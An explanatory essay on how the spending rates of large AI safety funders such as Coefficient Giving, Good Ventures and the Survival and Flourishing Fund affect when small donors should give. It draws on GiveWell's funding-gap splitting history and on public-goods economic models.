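# How large AI safety funders' spending rates affect when individual donors should give

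## How a large funder's spending changes the value of a small gift

A few very rich people supply most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, the research, policy work and advocacy meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Whether a smaller donor should give this year or hold the money for later depends partly on what these large donors are doing. A small gift might start a neglected project in one year but, in another, pay for something a foundation was about to fund anyway.

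### Two large funders and everyone else

A *large funder* is a foundation or very rich donor whose decisions noticeably change how much money the field has. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, looks for projects worth funding and recommends them to donors. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Coefficient Giving's grantmakers investigate the projects. Good Ventures makes most of the grants they recommend but can turn a recommendation down. Other grants come from the bodies listed in Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, including a public charity and an action fund. Tuna chairs the board that oversees the grantmakers, and Moskovitz sits on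 it.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a "virtual fund" that collects applications and organises their evaluation while Tallinn supplies most of the money. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the method. Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, entered curves showing how much good the next dollar would do for an applicant at each level of funding. Tallinn entered curves showing how far he wanted to defer to each recommender. Software calculated the grants from these curves, and Tallinn could then adjust the grants. Many of the fund's 2026 grants list both Tallinn and Moskovitz as sources.

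An *individual donor*, or small donor, gives anything from hundreds of dollars to a few hundred thousand a year, too little to change a large funder's overall budget. Most get no personal help from the large funders. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) offers tailored advice only to donors giving at least $250,000 a year. Donors below that level mostly rely on published recommendations, what they happen to know about a project, and the large funders' announcements.

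### Five terms

A funder's *spending rate* is how much it gives away in a year, expressed as an amount or as a share of its available capital. A foundation that has $1 billion and makes $80 million of grants in a year has a spending rate of $80 million, or 8 percent.

The *funding bar* is the lowest expected good per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. Coefficient Giving's global health teams have a "1000x bar" (quoted in *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz and Balsa Research 2026), so a grant must produce at least 1,000 units of benefit per US dollar on the organisation's own scale.

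A funder's *last dollar* is the final dollar it will give from its present capital. The expected value of that dollar is what a dollar saved today is worth to the funder. The idea comes from Good Ventures' budget planning in 2015 and 2016. If a foundation expects its final grants to save one life per $10,000, then $10,000 saved today is worth one life to it, ignoring investment returns.

A *funding gap* is money an organisation could use well that no one has yet agreed to give. A research group that needs $1 million for the year and has pledges of $700,000 has a gap of $300,000.

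*Substitution* happens when a small donor's gift replaces money a large funder would have given. The gift's real effect is then whatever the large funder does with the money it saves. (Donors call this "funging", from "fungible".) Suppose a foundation was going to fill a group's $300,000 funding gap, but someone else gives the group $50,000 and the foundation cuts its grant to $250,000. The group ends up with the same amount it would have had anyway, and the foundation has $50,000 to spend on something else.

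### What a gift is worth, and in which year

The expected good per dollar of a small gift, E, is

E = (1 − q)V + qL

V is the good per dollar done by the project the donor supports, q is the chance that a large funder would otherwise have paid, and L is the good per dollar that funder does with the money it saves. With probability 1 − q, a donated dollar adds to the project's funding and does V. With probability q, it frees a dollar of the large funder's money and does L.

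The same formula can be written as E = V − q(V − L), which shows more clearly when substitution matters. If the large funder's alternative is as good as the donor's project, V equals L and q has no effect on E. Substitution lowers E only to the extent that the project is better than the alternative.

L is the hardest of the three to estimate because it depends on where the saved money goes. If the funder has a fixed budget for the year, the money probably goes to the next project on this year's list. If the budget is flexible, the money stays in the endowment and is worth about as much as the last dollar. The money may also leave AI safety altogether, since Good Ventures funds other causes, such as global health, so a donor who cares only about AI safety should set L lower than Good Ventures would.

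To choose a year, the donor compares E now with g × E later, where g is the growth factor of the donor's investments multiplied by the chance that money still helps by then. Money might stop helping because the decisive events have already happened, for better or worse. If investments grow 10 percent in a year and there is a 95 percent chance that money is still useful at the end of it, g = 1.10 × 0.95, or roughly 1.05.

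Suppose a large funder makes few grants one year. Good projects go unfunded, and a small gift rarely replaces money the funder would have given. If the funder spends quickly instead, it has already paid for the best projects and might well pay for the next one too, even without a small gift.

| | q | V | L | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow year | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 |
| Fast year | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.12 |

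If g = 1.05, a donor in a slow year who expects a fast one next should give now, because 1.9 now is more than 1.05 × 1.12 = 1.18 later. A donor in a fast year who expects a slow one should wait, because 1.05 × 1.9 = 2.0 later is more than 1.12 now.

On these numbers, the donor in the slow year does better by giving now if the chance of a fast year next is above about 12 percent, because the possible loss from waiting is much larger than the 5 percent gain. For the donor in the fast year, waiting is still better if next year is just as fast, by 1.18 to 1.12, and the same reasoning will apply the year after that. Under the formula, it is better to put the gift off indefinitely whenever g is above 1 and nothing else changes. A realistic estimate of the chance that money will still help prevents this. A donor who puts that chance at 80 percent a year has g = 0.88 with the same investments, and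 then waiting is better only if a slower year is likely enough to make up for the risk.

Two cautions apply before anyone uses real figures.

A low spending rate doesn't always mean that good projects lack funding. Sometimes the funder can't find enough to spend its money on. *lukeprog's quick takes*, written by someone who was a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, gives this as the reason for the small number of grants to right-of-center policy groups that work on catastrophic risk from AI. Millions of dollars were available, but years of searching had turned up only a few groups above the bar. In a slow year of that kind, V isn't 2. A small donor looking at the same list of groups would find the same shortage, unless the donor thinks the bar itself is wrong. The reason for a funder's slow spending therefore matters a lot, but a donor who knows only the total can't tell what it is.

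Multiplying g by the average E can also overstate the value of waiting. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on the value of AI companies. This is only a suspicion, but suppose it is right and a small donor also holds AI shares. Next year, with even odds, either the shares rise by half and the large funders spend fast, making E 1.12, or the shares fall by 40 percent and the large funders spend slowly, making E 1.9. Average growth is 5 percent and the average E is 1.51, so multiplying the averages values a dollar held back at 1.59. Its expected value is actually (1.5 × 1.12 + 0.6 × 1.9) ÷ 2 = 1.41, because the donor has the most money when it does the least good. Holding something that keeps its value when AI shares fall would avoid this loss.

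### Why the best unfunded project lies just below the bar

Suppose a small donor agrees with a large funder about how good every project is. The funder ranks the projects it knows by good per dollar and funds them from the top down until it reaches its bar. The best project left for the small donor is just under the bar, so V is slightly less than that year's bar. Faster spending by the funder lowers the bar and therefore V.

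Such projects are not hard to find. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the recommendations that the fund's evaluators made beyond what Tallinn funded. A donor who shares their judgment could start at the top of that list.

A large funder that timed its spending perfectly would set this year's bar equal to the value of its last dollar, since otherwise it could do better by moving money between years. V would then be about equal to L, and the small donor could do no better than the funder's marginal grant. The slow year in the invented example, where V is twice L, therefore assumes either that something is keeping the funder from making grants it considers worthwhile, such as too few staff or a cautious budget, or that the donor has found a project to which the ranking doesn't apply.

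Coefficient Giving reports that it can typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. If that marginal funding counts as 1, V is between 2 and 5. The range deserves some caution because Coefficient Giving is asking for donors, its article doesn't show a calculation, and the estimate concerns opportunities that its staff select for people giving at least $250,000 a year. But the reasons for the range are specific and fit the exceptions to the rule. A project can be well above the bar and still have no money if the large funder hasn't seen it, won't fund it for reasons other than quality, or will fund it too late.

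**Projects the funder has not seen.** A funder can rank only the projects that reach it. To be sure of consideration in SFF's 2026 round, an applicant had to meet a deadline and obtain a Speculation Grant, an early grant that people called speculators can approve. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. That year's recommenders were very unlikely to see a researcher's application if it missed the deadline or no speculator backed it. For unseen projects, q is low, but V could be anything, and many of them are bad. Some projects that seem unseen have in fact been rejected. The easiest way for a donor to check is to ask the applicant where they have applied and what answer they got.

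**A large funder may turn down projects for reasons other than quality.** Coefficient Giving says that conservative groups could do useful work on AI policy but may still be a poor fit for Good Ventures. Sometimes the grantee needs other donors. A group working on European policy benefits from having identifiably European donors, and the evaluation group METR, according to *We need unhobbled donors*, cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation. The same post describes a shortage of "c4" money, which is not tax-deductible but which US law lets an organisation spend on lobbying without the limits that apply to ordinary charitable gifts. The post predicts that the largest funders will probably stay away from political grants, which is a little overstated, since Coefficient Giving has an action fund of this legal type. A donor should find out what a particular group can and can't accept before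 assuming that q is zero.

Many grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. A dollar from someone else then lets them accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures, which Coefficient Giving calls an implicit match. The small gift produces value V directly and also moves a large funder's dollar from a use worth L to one worth V, so its total effect is E = V + (V − L). With V = 2 and L = 1, E is 3, compared with 2 from the small gift alone. This holds only where the large funder is ready to give more and the grantee's limit is what prevents it.

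**Projects the funder will fund too late.** SFF's rounds take six to eight months, and the money arrives after the announcement. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that campaigning groups need money within weeks. Gates founded one such group, and the groups wrote most of their own entries in the post, so this is testimony from interested parties, though it's hard to see who else would know. Speculation Grants shorten the wait, since most organisations that win one have the money within a month of approval. Where there is still a delay but the large funder would have paid in the end, q is close to 1, and the donor adds L plus the value of starting some months sooner. Those months might account for all of the value of a campaign around a vote, but very little of the value of a three-year research programme.

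### Displacement in both directions

Substitution occurs when small gifts replace money that a large funder would have given. It happens because a funder that sees a gap shrink has less reason to fill it. According to Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors fund projects jointly, "everyone wants to be last" in nonprofit funding, because whoever waits keeps more money for the things that only they care about. To address this, the platform splits a project's cost among the funders who want it, in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If a large funder is giving $99 million and a small donor $1 million, and both want a $100,000 project, the small donor pays $1,000. This split is fair, but it doesn't remove substitution. The large funder would have paid that $1,000 too, so the effect of the small donor's gift is still whatever the large funder does with the money it saves.

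Large grants can also discourage small gifts. People hear that an organisation has received several million dollars from a foundation, conclude that it no longer needs their money, and stop giving. The organisation's income then rises by less than the grant, and it comes to depend on one funder. If that funder later spends more slowly, the small donors who used to cover part of the budget will have gone elsewhere, and it may take a long time to win them back.

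A small donor should respond to the two differently. Someone worried about replacing a large funder's money should look for projects where q is low. Someone about to stop giving because of a large grant should check whether the grant closed the gap, since the headline figure is a poor guide to what an organisation still needs. In the slow year above, a donor who assumed that the large funder would cover everything would set q at 1 and value the gift at 1, when it was worth 1.9.

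## Good Ventures' 5% budget and the "last dollar", 2015–2016

In late 2015 Good Ventures had to decide how much money to give away that year and how much to keep. Open Philanthropy was then a joint project of Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes a short list of "top charities" working on global health and poverty. Those charities had room for $100 million or more in donations. Most of the money at stake was for malaria nets and deworming pills, but the reasoning covered all of Good Ventures' giving, including AI. Small donors in any field could learn from two public posts how Good Ventures valued money it could keep for later.

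### A ceiling and a benchmark

*Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (GiveWell, 2015) described a rule that Open Philanthropy would recommend grants of at most 5 percent of the available capital in any one year. Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give away the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes, so the percentage would have to rise once there were enough staff to judge more grants.

GiveWell chose 5 percent for two reasons. US law requires private foundations to pay out at least that much each year, so a funder that gives less is giving slowly by the standards of large foundations. (The law applied to little of this money, because most of it was still the couple's personal wealth.) Five percent was also about what the couple could expect to earn on their investments after inflation, so the capital would keep its value while the staff learned.

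The 5 percent ceiling had little effect because giving stayed below it in both years. Open Philanthropy finished investigating less than $20 million of grants in 2015, evidently not counting the top charities, and over $100 million in 2016. A small donor who took 5 percent as a forecast would have overestimated Good Ventures' giving.

A grant had to look clearly better than the benchmark of giving the same money directly to some of the poorest people in the world, as the charity GiveDirectly does. Cash transfers could absorb very large sums at any time in the next couple of decades, so Good Ventures could save money and still give it this way later. The benchmark set a high bar for grants that helped Americans, because GiveWell assumed that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income, and the average American had about 100 times the income of a GiveDirectly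 recipient. Such a grant had to produce more than $100 of benefit per dollar.

GiveWell estimated that malaria nets were roughly ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and Good Ventures had room left in its budget. On those grounds alone, it should have filled the charities' funding gaps, but it held back because of how that might affect other donors.

### Filling, matching and splitting

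GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* had described the problem a year earlier. When two donors would each fill a charity's whole funding gap if the other didn't, neither has a reason to be honest about their plans.

One answer was for Good Ventures to wait until February, after individuals had done most of their giving in December, and then fill whatever gaps remained. The charities would get everything they needed, at the lowest cost to Good Ventures. But a December gift would then only reduce the February grant, so a donor who understood this would have no reason to give to these charities. Giving after February wouldn't help, since the gift would shrink the next year's gap. GiveWell guessed that most donors wouldn't notice, but it didn't want to make an offer that appealed only to people who had misunderstood it. The economist S. Nageeb Ali thought donors would notice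 eventually. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), he pointed to experiments in which people are slow to respond to a change in incentives but end up roughly where theory predicts.

Matching has the opposite effect. If Good Ventures matched individuals' donations dollar for dollar, individuals would have a strong reason to give while the offer was open. The drawback was that they would also decide how much Good Ventures spent and on which charities. Ali added that economists hadn't settled whether people respond to a match by giving half as much. SFF adopted matching a decade later.

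GiveWell chose splitting, in which Good Ventures would commit to a "fair share" of the gap, announce it, and not change it in response to other donors. Another donor's gift after the announcement would then raise the charity's income that season by the full amount of the gift.

Timing still mattered because GiveWell subtracted a charity's existing cash before measuring its funding gap. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), for example, was negotiating $70.4 million of net distributions and held or expected $20.1 million, leaving a gap of $50.3 million. A dollar that reached AMF in October would have reduced the gap by a dollar and, with a 50 percent split, Good Ventures' grant by 50 cents. In December, after the announcement, the same dollar would not have reduced that year's grant, so small donors had a reason to wait a few weeks.

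Ali also suggested a compromise in which Good Ventures paid half of the gap, waited for individuals to give, and then filled half of what was left. This would close more of the gap, but each dollar from an individual would add only 50 cents to the total.

### How GiveWell arrived at $44.4 million

GiveWell ranked funding gaps instead of charities, since a charity's first million dollars may do far more good than its twentieth. The top-ranked gaps, called "must-fund", totaled $24.9 million. Filling them would help a charity develop or reward it for meeting GiveWell's criteria, and Good Ventures was to cover them all. A wider set also included gaps that were clearly better than cash transfers and would suit individual donors. Good Ventures would give the larger of the must-fund total and half of the wider set.

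Based on the ranking in GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015), the wider set consisted of the first eight gaps and half of the ninth.

| Gap | Counted ($ million) | Good Ventures' grant ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Deworm the World, must-fund | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| AMF, must-fund | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| GiveDirectly, must-fund (incentive) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, must-fund | 1.0 | 1.0 |
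| GiveDirectly, must-fund (growth) | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Deworm the World, further work | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| AMF, likely needs for the year | 43.8 | 16.3 |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, likely needs for the year | 4.9 | 0 |
| AMF, less certain needs (half of $24.0 million) | 12.0 | 0 |
| Total | 88.8 | 44.4 |

The recommendation was $44.4 million, half of $88.8 million, because that was more than $24.9 million. Good Ventures funded the list in order until the money ran out partway through AMF's likely needs, leaving AMF $27.5 million short. GiveWell expected individuals to give about $15 million to all the top charities by the end of January, which would not fill AMF's gap even if AMF received all of it. A small donor could know all of this before giving that December.

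GiveWell admitted that 50 percent was somewhat arbitrary, and chose it partly for that reason. Basing the share on a forecast of what individuals would give would have amounted to filling the gap they were expected to leave.

### What splitting does over several years

Whether a split protects small gifts for longer than one season depends on what happens to the unfilled part of the gap. Shulman (2016) analyzed this in *Annual splitting of funding gaps* and noted that he did some consulting for GiveWell.

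Suppose a donor gives $100 after Good Ventures has paid its half of a charity's funding gap, and the rest of the gap carries over. The next year's gap is $100 smaller, so Good Ventures pays $50 less. It pays $25 less the year after that, and $12.50 less in the third year. After those three years the charity has only $12.50 more than if the donor had kept the money. Shulman's extreme case is a funder that pays half of a $1 billion gap every day in December. Even without small donors, only 47 cents of the gap would be left by the end of the month, so a gift made early in the month would have added almost nothing.

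Real gaps don't carry over perfectly. Suppose a fraction x of the unfilled gap lapses each year because the opportunity has gone. The gift saves that fraction at once. Of the rest, Good Ventures would have paid for half the following year, and the other half would have faced the same risk again. The total is

x + x(1 − x)/2 + x((1 − x)/2)² + … = 2x/(1 + x)

If 10 percent lapses each year, a $100 gift adds about $18. At 25 percent it adds $40, and at 50 percent about $67. It adds the full $100 only if everything lapses within the year.

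A reader pointed out to Shulman that early money may help a young charity grow and so leave it with a bigger funding gap later, which would offset some of the substitution. Shulman agreed and counted this as part of the rate at which gaps lapse. That rate probably varies a lot in AI safety too. If a researcher runs out of money and takes another job, the gap lapses completely, while an established group that wants larger reserves will still want them next year.

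The split delayed substitution but did not prevent it, so GiveWell's assurance that the rule would avoid "any reality or appearance of 'funging'" held for only one giving season.

Good Ventures dropped the rule after that season. From 2016 it based its total for the top charities on its own budget and priorities, regardless of the size of their gaps, so the gifts of December 2015 probably kept more of their effect than Shulman's figures suggest. Such a budget protects small gifts better than a split does, but some substitution remains, since a charity that needs less may lose part of its share to the next on the list.

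### Why saved money came to look better than malaria nets

The ceiling stayed at 5 percent in 2016, but the benchmark changed. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a "very tentative, unstable guess" that the last dollar would do more good than giving to the top charities right away. He now described cash transfers as something like a lower bound on how much good saved money could do.

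The last dollar would do more good than malaria nets only if Good Ventures could find billions of dollars' worth of better grants, and in 2015 GiveWell couldn't see where those would come from. A year of much larger grantmaking made such grants easier to imagine, but Karnofsky attributed most of the change in view to further thought and discussion, including with Shulman. Future generations or farmed animals might matter so much that a dollar spent helping them would do more good than one spent on nets, and causes such as AI risk might come to need far more money.

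Karnofsky gave a rough illustration with four possibilities: the moral value of the far future, the moral importance of animals, a large need for money in some outstanding cause such as AI or pandemics, and something nobody had thought of. Each had an independent 10 percent chance of making the last dollar five times as good as the top charities. The chance that at least one comes true is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344, or about 34 percent.

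Multiplying by five gives 1.72, so on these assumptions a saved dollar is worth about 1.7 times a dollar given to the top charities now, even if it is worth nothing when all four possibilities fail. In that case, it could still fund cash transfers. At the time, GiveWell rated its other top charities at three to seven times the value of cash, so including this fallback raises the figure to between 1.8 and 1.9.

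The calculation supports the conclusion, and each chance could fall to about 5.4 percent before the 1.72 dropped below 1. The result is much more sensitive to the assumption that the four possibilities are independent. If either all four came true or none did, the chance would be 10 percent and the value at most 0.8 with the fallback included, so giving now would be better. Two of them do seem related, since concern for future generations is a large part of the case for spending on AI risk. Treating those two as one leaves three chances, with a combined probability of 27 percent and a value of 1.36 before the fallback, which is still above 1.

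Karnofsky's calculation also ignores time. If the net effect of investment growth and the risk that money stops being useful reduces a saved dollar's value by more than about 42 percent, the result falls from 1.72 to below 1. The 10 percent figures were only illustrative, and nobody had estimated them.

Under the 2015 benchmark, a small donor's gift for malaria nets lost about nine-tenths of its effect if it replaced Good Ventures' money, but under the new guess it lost none of it unless the donor cared only about malaria.

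### What an AI safety donor could have learned

Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, within 20 years. He called reducing its risks an outstanding cause but had so far seen few grants to make. There might be billions of dollars' worth of grants to make in several years, partly because Open Philanthropy was trying to build up the field.

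So a reader in December 2016 could tell that the funder was spending slowly and intended to spend much faster. That favoured giving early, if the donor could find a good project that Open Philanthropy had missed. GiveWell explained that when Open Philanthropy's staff liked a project, they often recommended a single grant to fill its whole funding gap, which left little to suggest to individuals.

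A small gift to a project under investigation was therefore quite likely to replace Good Ventures' money. A gift to people or small groups the staff hadn't examined was more likely to add to total funding. There were probably many of these, because GiveWell described Open Philanthropy as short of time relative to funding. A donor who knew such a group well had good reason to give in 2016 and little to gain by waiting for a larger funder. Someone without that knowledge would lose little by waiting, since Good Ventures was also holding most of its money.

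By early 2018, Open Philanthropy had dropped the idea of a single benchmark and planned to divide the capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for deciding when to spend. At least half would probably go to work judged by its effect on the long-term future, and about a tenth to GiveWell-style charities. Giving might not peak for ten years or more. The division into buckets was mildly good news for an AI safety donor whose gift replaced a grant, because the money saved was now more likely to stay with work on the long-term future.

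### Changing allocations slowly

Acting fully on the new guess would have meant cutting grants to the top charities to almost nothing in 2016, and another change of mind might have meant restoring them a year later. The swing could have exceeded $100 million a year. Karnofsky thought this would make it extremely hard for grantees and other donors to plan. Open Philanthropy would instead review its allocations about once a year and keep to them in between. If it wanted to give a cause less, it would hold the amount steady for a while and then reduce it on a schedule. It could raise allocations more quickly, since it was still spending less than it intended to. Good Ventures gave the top charities $50 million in 2016, similar to the year before, even though Karnofsky guessed that the money would do more good later.

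A small donor could reasonably use such a policy to forecast the next year's grants. Tentative plans were less reliable. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022, but GiveWell reported that Open Philanthropy reduced this to $350 million after markets fell. The next year, Open Philanthropy committed $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year (Berger and Oehlsen, *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*). The three-year commitment gave everyone time to plan, and GiveWell had already been spending carefully in case of a cut, but the annual amount still fell by about 70 percent from 2022.

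### The dispute over partial funding

In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Benjamin Ross Hoffman thought it made little sense for Good Ventures to fund the top charities only partially. Hoffman asked why Good Ventures funded them at all if its last dollar was better than the top charities, and why it didn't fund them fully if the last dollar was worse. Paying half encouraged individuals to believe both that an expert funder considered these charities the best use of money and that there wasn't enough money to fund them fully, and Hoffman doubted that both could be true.

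He also objected to the 50 percent. He thought Good Ventures was so much richer than the other donors that its fair share looked more like 80 percent or above, and that the other donors had done nothing to justify bargaining with them. Spending 5 percent a year gave Good Ventures twenty years of reserves, even before investment returns, while its grantees got much smaller reserves. He suggested that Open Philanthropy could give them larger ones or let people it trusted make grants on its behalf. Hoffman's last complaint, which bears most directly on small donors, was that people he knew of had avoided looking into a promising project because they feared getting in Open Philanthropy's way.

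Karnofsky replied in the comments that in 2015 the staff had thought the last dollar would do slightly less good than a donation to the top charities. Full funding would have made Good Ventures' own dollars do slightly more good, but individuals would have moved their money to weaker uses, and the staff guessed that this loss would outweigh the gain. He denied that splitting was adversarial and described it as an attempt to reach the agreement that a friendly conversation with thousands of donors would have produced, if one had been possible. He thought 50 percent was within the range of a fair long-term share because individual giving was likely to grow. He added that full funding would have been hard to reverse and that the staff had little time to think it through.

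"Not by much" is hard to reconcile with the figures from 2015, when the benchmark was cash and GiveWell estimated that nets were about ten times as good. It makes sense only if the staff privately expected to do much better than the benchmark. A small donor who took the published benchmark as the value of the money Good Ventures saved would have overestimated how much good was lost when their gift replaced one from Good Ventures.

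Hoffman's dilemma also leaves out reasons for partial funding. A funder that is unsure what its last dollar is worth can sensibly put some money into each option, and Karnofsky's worry about individual donors leaving would justify partial funding if it was correct. Neither Hoffman nor Karnofsky had much evidence about whether it was. According to *Outreach Update for Board* (Arjmand and Hassenfeld, 2022), GiveWell's income from other donors was flat from 2015 to 2017, so partial funding didn't bring quick growth. But GiveWell was making little effort to attract donors in those years, and nobody knows what full funding would have done.

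### What donors did when GiveWell held money back in 2021

Better evidence came in November 2021, when GiveWell announced in *We aim to cost-effectively direct around $1 billion annually by 2025* that it would hold about $110 million of that year's money for later. GiveWell expected to have $560 million and had found $400 million of grants at least eight times as good as cash, plus $50 million at five to eight times. Its 22 researchers couldn't find more such grants fast enough. If the $110 million later went to grants at least five times as good as cash, it would do at least as much good as giving $550 million to GiveDirectly immediately.

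Only Open Philanthropy's money would be delayed, and everyone else's would go out on the usual schedule. GiveWell said openly that many gifts would in effect replace money that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have granted that year. Unusually, small donors could read before giving that their own gifts would probably have this effect.

Donors could also find out where the saved money would go, because GiveWell (2021) explained in its answers to donors' questions that Open Philanthropy had committed to spending it on GiveWell's recommendations. An Open Philanthropy dollar replaced by a donor's gift would therefore pay for a similar grant a year or two later. GiveWell still preferred to receive gifts immediately because they helped it plan, but it accepted that some donors with very good investments might want to wait.

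GiveDirectly responded the next day with *Don't wait* (2021), which argued that there was already plenty of need. Some press coverage was also critical. Donations still rose in 2021 among donors of every size. People giving under $10,000 gave a total of $31 million, up from $22 million, and people giving between $100,000 and $1 million also gave $31 million, up from $18 million. But these totals cover the whole year, and the announcement came in late November, so donations could still have fallen in December.

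GiveWell's staff later reviewed the episode for its board. Most of the donors they had spoken to understood the decision and weren't worried by it, according to GiveWell's *Assorted updates*. Some held back their donations or gave less than they might have. Others gave more in 2022, when GiveWell told them it was short of money. The staff found it hard to say how much the announcement had cost overall, and thought they had made too much of the issue.

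All of this evidence comes from global health, where GiveWell has a large and varied group of donors, many of whom probably never think about substitution. AI safety donors may follow the large funders more closely and react more strongly. The episode shows that some people wait when a large funder says it will wait, but it gives no useful estimate of how many.

Donors who waited don't seem to have gained much. By July 2022 GiveWell expected to have more good grants than money, partly because Open Philanthropy had cut its planned allocation. A gift in 2021 would have left more of Open Philanthropy's committed money for 2022, so it would have had roughly the same effect as a gift in 2022. Waiting could have helped only through investment returns, and markets had fallen. Even after the surplus ended, a donor in a later forum post, *Do the GiveWell charities need money currently*, still cited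 the 2021 decision as a reason to think that the charities might have enough.

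## Models of giving alongside a funder who spends faster or slower

GiveWell and its donors had to guess how they would react to one another's gifts. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s as the private provision of a *public good*, something that benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever pays. Research that makes AI less dangerous fits this definition. Their models yield exact answers about when a small donor should give, but AI safety funding only partly fits the models' assumptions.

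### The neutrality result

In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) proved that a small transfer of wealth among people who all contribute to a public good doesn't change the total they give. In their model, each person divides their wealth between private spending and gifts, and cares only about that spending and the total everyone gives.

Suppose one person has $180 and another has $120, and each wants the total given to equal what they spend on themselves. The richer one gives $80 and the poorer one $20, so the total is $100 and each has $100 left. If $10 moves from the richer to the poorer before they give, they give $70 and $30, and the total and the amount each has left stay the same.

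Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short general proof. A contributor with income wᵢ, when the others give G₋ᵢ, is in the same position as someone with wᵢ + G₋ᵢ to divide, and wants a larger total when that sum is larger. Each total G therefore corresponds to exactly one value of the sum, hᵢ(G). Adding up wᵢ + G₋ᵢ = hᵢ(G) over n contributors gives

W + (n − 1)G = h₁(G) + … + hₙ(G)

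where W is the contributors' combined income. Individual incomes have dropped out, so moving money among the contributors can't change G.

Similar reasoning applies to a small donor's gift, although the gift is new money rather than a transfer. A large funder divides its capital between this year's AI safety grants and everything else, including later grants and other causes. When someone else gives $1,000 to AI safety, the effect is the same as giving the funder $1,000 more to divide. If the funder would put 5 cents of an extra dollar into AI safety this year, each dollar donated raises this year's total by 5 cents, and the other 95 cents go to the funder's other uses. In the formula for E, q is 0.95.

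This holds only if the funder can cut its own grants by as much as the donor gives. A foundation that gives nothing to a campaign group has no grant to cut. But some offset can occur even if the funder and donor support different projects. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Itaya about donors who link projects. Suppose one person pays only for project A, another only for project B, and a third for both. If money moves from the supporter of A to the supporter of B, the third person shifts some giving from B to A, and both totals stay the same. A large funder that supports most of a field links most of the field's projects this way, so a small gift may help a group the donor has never heard of.

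Other conditions fail more clearly. The funder has to care about the total given, not its own contribution, but Good Ventures in 2015 had committed to a fixed share of each season's gap. The funder also has to know about the gift or predict it, and a foundation may not hear of a $5,000 gift until it reads the group's accounts. Finally, a dollar has to be equally useful whoever gives it, which isn't true for a group that needs money from many sources.

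The theory also fails to explain why thousands of small donors give. According to Faias and colleagues, Andreoni showed in 1988 that it predicts only the richest will give when there are many potential contributors. He explained small donors' giving by proposing that people also enjoy giving for its own sake, the "warm glow". That explains small donors' behaviour better than a foundation's. A professional funder that reviews a group's budget each year probably behaves more as the theory predicts than anyone else in the field.

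### Why a patient donor saves beside an impatient funder

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) adds time to this picture. In its model, donors with fixed budgets fund one public good and choose only when to spend. Unspent money earns interest, and extra spending in any one year has diminishing returns. The donors differ in their *discount rates*, meaning how much less they value a benefit for each year it is delayed.

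The arithmetic is simplest when doubling a year's spending halves the value of the next dollar. The field's only donor would then spend a share of their capital each year equal to their discount rate, so someone with a 5 percent rate would spend 5 percent.

Now add a second donor. If total spending in year t is Xₜ and the interest rate is r, a dollar saved until then is worth

e^((r − δ)t) / Xₜ

to a donor with discount rate δ. A donor should spend only in the years when this value is highest. While an impatient funder is spending, the value must be the same in all those years by the funder's own discount rate, because otherwise the funder would move money between them. For someone with a lower discount rate, the value then rises every year. The patient donor does best to spend nothing until the impatient funder has run out.

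If both choose their schedules at the outset, the patient donor starts spending after

T = (1/δ₁) × ln(1 + (δ₁/δ₂) × (K₁/K₂))

years, where δ₁ and K₁ are the impatient funder's discount rate and capital, and δ₂ and K₂ are the patient donor's. Take a funder with $1 billion and a 5 percent rate, and a donor with $1 million and a rate of 0.5 percent. The donor waits 184 years. At 5 percent interest the million has by then grown to about $10 billion, and 0.5 percent of that is $50 million, which is what the funder had been spending each year. The donor waits until they are rich enough to take the funder's place.

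If both start with $1 billion, the wait is 48 years. Trammell suggested a similar wait, fifty years, to a reader in the discussion of *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current problems*. His example had a perfectly patient donor and one equally large funder with ordinary impatience.

In Trammell's model, patience is worth most to the smallest donors. The advantage to a patient donor of acting on their own discount rate instead of a higher one typically grows without limit as their share of the money shrinks. A tiny fund makes almost no difference while a large one is spending, but it could be the only money left afterwards. Impatient donors have a "first-mover advantage" because they can spend quickly and leave patient donors to fund the later years. When donors can instead keep revising their plans in response to each other, the model has many equilibria, and in some of them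 the donors cooperate without waste.

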